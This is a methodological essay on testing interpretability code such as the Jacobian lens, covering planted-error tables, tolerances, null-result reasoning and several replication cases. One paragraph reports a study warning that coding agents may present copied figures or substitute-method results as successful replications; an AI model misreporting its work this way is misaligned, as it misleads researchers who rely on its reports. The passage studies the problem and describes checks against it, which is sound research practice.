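| Planted error | Null operation | Read-back | Analytic oracle | Finite difference | Reference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook discards the edit | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Swap has its sign reversed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
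| Swap uses Vᵀ instead of V† | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Fitting code transposes J | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Swap uses lens vectors not scaled to length one | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Program records a block's input instead of its output | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Fitting code averages over targets instead of summing | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |

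No single test catches all seven errors. The null-operation tests catch only the recording error, and only because the program still writes to the block's output.

The read-back check and the analytic oracle together catch six errors. The reference comparison catches the same three as the analytic oracle, but it can also reveal problems that occur in a full-size model and not in a tiny one. The finite-difference check catches only the transposed J here, but it is still useful because it works on the real model without a published lens.

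If the method calls for lens vectors of length one, leaving them unscaled is a bug that all five tests miss. Adding the earlier comparison of the activation's length before and after the swap catches it.

Several entries depend on details of the test, such as how much the lens vectors overlap and whether the tester writes the finite-difference code separately, so she needs to plant the errors in her own program instead of relying on a general table.

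Planting errors one at a time can also miss cases where two errors cancel. For the earlier pair of lens vectors, a swap strength of 2.5 exactly cancels the error from using Vᵀ, so the read-back check catches either mistake alone but passes when both are present. With both mistakes, the check fails on a second pair with a cosine of 0.3, where coordinates that start at (2, 1) read back as (0.25, 2.75) instead of (1, 2).

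### Who works out the expected values?

The analytic oracle catches a wrong average only if the expected matrix is right. If the person who coded the average also derives that matrix, she may misread the formula the same way both times, and the test will pass.

One of JLence's tests, for example, would not catch a misreading of the formula. The developer coded the average over pairs of positions, then checked for the diagonal value that this reading implies. The reading is reasonable, but the check would have passed even if the reading were wrong. JLence's comparison with the model's own logits depends less on the developer's reading, because the expected values come from the model.

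A test can still fail when it shares a misreading with the code, though only for some misreadings. Suppose a programmer uses dot products instead of coordinates in both the swap and the read-back check. In the earlier example, the dot products are 2.6 and 2.2, so the check requires 2.2 and 2.6 after the swap. The actual values are 2.44 and 2.36, because this faulty swap doesn't fully exchange the dot products when the vectors overlap, so the check fails. If she had copied the program's current output into the test as the expected value, the test would pass and could only detect later changes.

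The same problem arises when a coding assistant writes both the tool and its tests. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had coding agents reimplement four papers without the original code. They warn that an agent given only a prompt may count copied figures, or results from a substitute method, as successful replications. Their system therefore requires the agent to record evidence for each claim, and it runs checks outside the agent.

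All twelve runs passed these checks, and the agents matched all 158 recorded claims. However, repeated runs divided the papers into claims differently and used different rules to accept a match. A pass is weaker evidence when the rule was not fixed beforehand. Hans and Bilionis did not measure how often agents repeat a misreading in their own tests.

A safer approach is for a second person to work out the expected values from the written method before seeing the code. A separate session with a coding assistant can do the same if it receives the paper but not the program. Two sessions with the same model may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so a person should check the choices that have caused trouble before, such as the side of the block, the target layer, the averaging rule and the length of the lens vectors.

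### Which tests to run first, and which to repeat

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because a failure there can save an expensive fit.

| Test | Approximate cost | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Small models with known Jacobians, including the planted errors | Seconds on a CPU | After a change to the tool's code |
| Null operations and the partners that must change the output | About a dozen forward runs | For each new model, device, number format or library version |
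| Read-back check | One forward run per edit | In every experiment |
| Finite differences | Two forward runs and one backward pass for each pair of random vectors and each step size | For each new model, device, number format or library version |
| Comparison with a published lens | Minutes to hours, mostly for the fit | After a change to the fitting code, and for each new model family |

JLence's four checks take seconds on an Apple M3 Max. Computing the full Jacobian from a small amount of text takes about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 13 minutes for one with 7 billion and 20 minutes for one with 9 billion. A fit on 1,000 prompts would take much longer.

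Errors in the algebra, such as a transposed J or a wrong average, are the same on every device, so the tester can check for them once on a small model and again only when the code changes. Whether an edit reaches the model depends on the setup, including the type of a layer's output and whether a hook creates a 16-bit copy. The tester should repeat the tests of whether edits reach the model with the real run's settings, including its batch size and whether it generates text. Tests on a tiny model built from the library's own layers are also worth rerunning after upgrading the library, since they take only seconds.

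JLence runs its models in 32-bit numbers with the plain attention routine, on PyTorch 2.5.1 and transformers 5.13.0. Passing its checks in that setup is little evidence that a run in bfloat16 with a faster attention routine would be correct. Under its instructions, the checks are run on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, but the France–China swap is run on the instruction-tuned version. The two share an architecture, so the algebra should carry over, but it would be easy to run the checks on both.

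### Setting the tolerance in advance

A tolerance has to be larger than the error correct code can produce and smaller than the error a bug would produce. The tester can estimate both limits before seeing the result, using rounding bounds or repeated runs for the lower one and the planted errors for the upper one.

In the earlier read-back example, rounding to bfloat16 moves the coordinates by about 0.002, while using Vᵀ moves them by 0.6. A tolerance of 0.035 is about 17 times the rounding error and about a seventeenth of the error from using Vᵀ. The exact tolerance hardly matters because the gap between the two errors is so wide.

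The gap is much narrower for the comparison with a published lens. In the Olmo work, two samples of prompts gave a cosine of 0.987, and recording the wrong side of a block gave 0.96. These values are 0.013 and 0.04 below 1. A threshold of 0.977 would be 0.023 below 1, which is within a factor of two of both distances. The two cosines come from different models, so this threshold is only an illustration.

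If the two limits overlap, no tolerance will work. The tester then needs more precise numbers, more prompts or an input on which the bug has a larger effect, such as two lens vectors that overlap more.

A researcher should write the tolerance down before running the test. If correct code then fails because she underestimated the rounding error, she can widen the tolerance. She should then rerun the tests on the code with planted errors, because they may now miss some errors they used to catch.

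## How much does a null result show once the tests have passed?

A null result is more informative once the tests have passed, and a calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose a researcher thinks an effect is as likely to exist as not. If it exists and her code is correct, she has a 20% chance of getting a null result. If the effect doesn't exist, or a bug has disabled the experiment, that chance is 95%.

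With a 30% chance of a bug, the probability of a null result when the effect is real is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.425

Real and absent effects were equally likely at the start, so the probability that the effect is real after a null result is

0.425 / (0.425 + 0.95) = 0.31

If testing lowers the chance of a bug to 3%, the same calculation gives 0.19. The null result also makes a bug more likely, because correct code would sometimes have found the effect. In the 30% case, the chance of a bug rises to 41%.

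To lower the chance of a bug from 30% to 3%, the tests have to catch about 93% of bugs, weighted by how likely each bug is. In the previous section, the read-back check and the analytic oracle together caught six of seven planted errors. If a real bug were equally likely to be any of those seven, passing both tests would leave a 6% chance of a bug.

Testing the code can't make up for a weak experiment. The table shows the probability that the effect is real after a null result:

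| Chance of a bug | Experiment misses 5% of real effects | Misses 20% | Misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 31% | 43% |
| 3% | 7% | 19% | 39% |
| 0% | 5% | 17% | 39% |

In the last column, even perfect code leaves the researcher not much wiser than she was at the start.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

The developer of the GPT-2 reimplementation mentioned earlier compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts. At each layer, they checked how highly each lens ranked the token the model predicted next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and roughly 5 to 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43.

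On GPT-2 medium, the developer reports that the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at one of 23 layers. The reported ranks at that layer are 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. A lower rank is better, so either the two numbers are swapped or the Jacobian lens did worse at that layer too.

The code had passed the identity and finite-difference checks described earlier. Passing the finite-difference check makes a reversed sign or a mistaken transpose in the fitting code very unlikely, but neither check tests the choice of layer, the target or the average over positions.

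A transpose error in the readout could have passed both checks, because the identity check can't detect one and the finite-difference check may not run the readout code. Such an error would also fit the results, since J_ℓ is close to a multiple of the identity near the end of the model, so transposing it changes little there and much more in the early layers. A correct lens that works poorly on GPT-2 could produce the same pattern. To help separate the two explanations, the developer could repeat the comparison with J deliberately transposed. If the early-layer ranks improved, the original readout would be suspect.

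One of the developer's follow-up tests gives another reason to investigate. Both lenses add the same bias to the logits, and this bias favours common tokens. Without it, the Jacobian lens's rank for the right token at layer 0 worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so random ranking would average about 25,000. A rank this much worse than chance suggests that something systematically pushes the right tokens down, possibly a bug or a few very large coordinates that favour rare tokens.

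When the developer left out the first 0, 16 or 32 positions of each sequence, the mean early-layer rank was 8,320, 1,937 and 408 respectively. Each step cut the rank by more than a factor of four, and 32 was the largest value tried, so a higher value might do better still. The two checks can't show which setting is right, because all three settings give a correct average of correct derivatives. The Jacobian lens still lost at every layer under all three, and fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help either.

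In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also tried skipping the first few tokens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no meaningful improvement. Evidently, a setting that made little difference on this model can change the result twentyfold on another.

### What the comparison measured

The GPT-2 developer presents the comparison as a direct test of the claim that the Jacobian lens corrects for changes in coordinates between layers. But Gurnee and colleagues report a similar result on Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens matched the model's next-token predictions less well than either the logit lens or the tuned lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", because they want the lens to show what the model is working with on the way to its answer.

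They judged the Jacobian lens on prompts with a known intermediate step, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. On all six sets of such prompts, it ranked the intermediate words higher than the other two lenses did. The GPT-2 comparison didn't test how the lens ranks intermediate words. If the lens does worse at next-token prediction even when it works as intended, the null result was about equally likely whether or not it works. In the calculation above, the probability would then stay at 50%, however well the developer had tested the code.

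The developer's other measure is more relevant because the Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens. The developer compared how well the two lenses predicted each of the next five tokens at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, giving the right token a probability thousands of times lower.

That gap is suspiciously large. Giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability results in a loss of 10.8 nats. GPT-2 small's own final output has a loss of roughly 3 nats on the next token, and tokens further ahead are harder to predict. The Jacobian lens must therefore have scored about as badly as a uniform guess, or worse. A lens can only score that badly by giving high probability to the wrong tokens, so this measure partly reflects overconfidence.

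On this measure, the gap between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens is smaller in the larger model, although the developer also concludes that it widens. The gap on GPT-2 medium grows with distance, from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth, but all five values are below the 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small.

### Adding back the identity

The developer who fitted the lens on GPT-2 medium and checked the code against PyTorch's Jacobian function also found that the Jacobian lens predicted the model's next token less well than the logit lens. Two separate programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, so the agreement makes it less likely that a bug explains the first result.

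The second developer traced the problem to a few directions that J amplifies about ten times as much as the part of the residual stream that passes straight through. These directions favour punctuation and grammatical words over content. The proposed fix is to replace J with J + λI, which gives the passed-through part more weight. With this change, the lens scored 0.294 at layer 12, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

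Some improvement was inevitable, because when λ is very large, λI dominates J and the final normalisation removes the scale, so the readout turns into the logit lens. In the spider example from the beginning, h = (1, 2) and Jh = (7, 2). With λ = 2, Jh + λh = (9, 6), and "spider" still comes first. With λ = 10, the sum is (17, 22), and "legs" comes first, as in the logit lens.

A score is therefore evidence that J contains something useful only if it exceeds the logit lens's score, not if it merely rises towards it. The margin at layer 12 is 0.019. The developer says the quality results come from one small model and one metric, with samples as small as 32 in places. If the developer chose λ on the same prompts that produced the score, some of the margin may be luck.

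The result still suggests that J carries usable information on GPT-2 medium and that its parts have the wrong relative weights for this task. Misreading the averaging rule can also shift the balance between the identity and the rest of J, so it would be worth ruling out that error before attributing the result to the model.

### Successful edits as positive controls

A positive control is a case where an effect is already known to exist. If the tool fails to find the effect, the tool is probably at fault. The GPT-2 comparison had no positive control, because the developer didn't show the same code recovering an intermediate word in a model where others had already found it.

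*JLence*'s developer reports reproducing five of the paper's six main findings. One test prompts the model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" between 2nd and 4th at layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranks it between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" reaches the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking six layers earlier than it does with the logit lens, with "France" close behind.

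The developer also compared how often each lens's top word matched the model's top word. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens tied with the Jacobian lens or beat it in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian lens led at layer 19, matching 10.7% of the time against 2.7% for the logit lens. Small model size may therefore partly explain why the Jacobian lens does badly on GPT-2, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Jacobian lens did worst on the same kind of measure in Sonnet 4.5, which is presumably much larger.

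The swaps of "France" for "China" are positive controls for the editing code. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the swap changed the answer about the continent from Europe (probability 0.88) to Asia (0.90). When the question was about Germany, the same edit left the probability of "Beijing" at about 0.005. An edit that never reached the model, or one in an arbitrary direction, would not produce both results.

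The sixth finding, selectivity, is that removing lens directions should damage multi-step reasoning more than automatic tasks. JLence did not reproduce this finding in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

The swaps are only partial evidence that this null result is sound, because JLence uses separate code for swapping two concepts and for removing a set of directions. Suppose a tool has a 30% chance of a bug, and a positive control succeeds 90% of the time if the code it runs is correct and 5% of the time if that code has a bug. If the control runs all the relevant code, its success lowers the chance of a bug to 2%. If half of the possible bugs are in code the control doesn't run, the chance falls only to 18%. A closer control would remove the single direction for "France" and check that the model becomes less likely to answer "Paris".

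The lens may also have been fitted on too little text. To save memory, the developer recommends using only about 128 tokens to compute the Jacobian for the ablation on the 9-billion-parameter model, whereas the paper used 1,000 sequences of that length. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the readout from a lens fitted on just one prompt "pretty respectable", but predicts that errors in the lens vectors will matter more when researchers edit a model.

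Whether the ablation result is null depends on which scores are compared. The developer found no selectivity because removing a random set of directions lowered reasoning scores about as much as removing the lens directions did. But removing the lens directions damaged reasoning about twice as much as automatic tasks, whereas removing random directions damaged automatic tasks more. That difference is in the direction the paper predicts, but it's hard to tell how much of it is noise without knowing the number of test questions.

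JLence has better evidence against selectivity from an experiment with its own positive control. The developer replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish text. In the original study, this changed the model's answer about which language the text was in, but the model still continued the text in Spanish. In JLence's models the answer changed too, so the edit reached the model, but the continuation also switched to French. A dead hook can't explain this failure to replicate, although an edit that was too strong might.

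The review describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. The lens found the expected intermediate words in foreign-language prompts and in prompts with misspelled words, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. The review suggests that experimenter error or a less capable model may have caused the failures. The successes make a fault in the shared fitting code less likely, but they don't rule out a mistake in the new test questions, or questions that the model couldn't answer in a single pass. The review therefore recommends checking a new lens on questions with known intermediate steps, and making sure that the model can answer them without writing out its reasoning.

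### No introspection in Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher tried to reproduce an experiment in which Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic, added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial succeeded if the model noticed the injection, named the concept, did so before its own output could reveal the concept, and remained coherent. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met these criteria in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In the attempted reproduction, Llama 3.1 405B never met them in 400 trials, and it never reported an injected thought in 80 trials without an injection.

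The researcher doesn't report a read-back check, but the outputs give some evidence that the injection worked. At high strengths, the vector for capital letters made the model repeat "caps", and the vector for love produced broken sentences full of "lovely" and "beautiful". The edit therefore reached the model, and its direction and sign were at least roughly right. At low strengths, the text was coherent but the concept didn't appear. A finer search around the boundary between these two ranges found no successes, and neither did a search over three other layers.

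This control can't show that the edit matched Lindsey's. For example, an edit that covered more token positions than the original could produce the same repetition and make the model incoherent before it could report anything. The researcher lists the injection software and the 8-bit number format, needed to fit the model into memory, as possible causes. Running a smaller Llama model in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats would show how much the format changes the effect of an injection.

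The total of 400 trials also overstates how thorough the search was. The trials covered two concepts, five strengths and two prompt versions, with 20 trials for each combination. If only one strength works, only 80 trials could have succeeded. With a true success rate of 20% in those trials, 80 failures in a row would be almost impossible, and with a rate of 5% they would happen about 1.7% of the time. If only one concept and one prompt version work too, only 20 trials could have succeeded, and a 5% success rate would produce no successes 36% of the time.

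Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. A scorer that never accepted an answer as meeting all four conditions would also give 0 out of 400 and 0 out of 80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did accept that the model named the concept at high strengths. Giving it a few invented answers that meet all four conditions would test whether it can recognize such an answer.

The researcher tentatively concludes that this kind of introspection comes from Anthropic's training and not from size alone. The null result is consistent with that explanation, but a difference in the injection, the number format or the choice of concepts could also explain it. The result also covers only what the model reports. Other studies the researcher cites found signs that middle layers in open models register an injected concept, but that the signal fades before it reaches the output.

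### When correct code still misleads

A correct tool can also miss something that is there. Researchers modified the Jacobian lens by holding parts of the normalisation and the MLPs fixed during backpropagation, and found concepts in early layers that the original lens didn't show. At the word "Verona", their version ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the original ranks it below 1,000th. Someone who used only the original lens might have concluded that the model hadn't yet connected Verona with Italy.

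An effect found with correct code can also suggest the wrong explanation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, 2023) describes such a case for subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction.

A network could turn an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and output twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value follows the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but because it is always zero, only the third carries the input to the output.

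A run with x = 1 has hidden values (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher patches in the part of a run with x = 3 that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two runs differ by 2 in the first value, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the first two values, which gives (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as in the run with x = 3. The researcher could easily conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0), although this direction leaves out the third value, the only one the network actually uses.

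The tests for programming errors wouldn't help, because the code is correct. The patched activation also passes a read-back check, because it has the intended component along (1, 1, 0). Patching the two values separately reveals the problem. Changing the first from 1 to 3 leaves the output at 1, and patching the second changes nothing because it is zero in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, on the "Mary and John" task and on factual recall. They still accept subspace patching in some cases, and they give an example of a direction they trust because earlier work had located the feature.

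In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some explanations that people would find intuitive and useful. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is about how to interpret a successful patch, and neither side claims that the patches failed to do what the code specified.

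A similar doubt applies to swaps along lens vectors. When replacing "France" with "China" changes the answer to "Beijing", the model may have looked up China's capital, or the "China" vector may have pushed it directly towards "Beijing". To distinguish these explanations, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. In the middle layers of their models, swapping the countries worked better than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the country to find the capital. In the review's replication on Qwen, swapping the answers always worked better, possibly because the questions were too easy. The Qwen swaps can still serve as a positive control for the editing code, but they are weak evidence that the model reasons in two steps.
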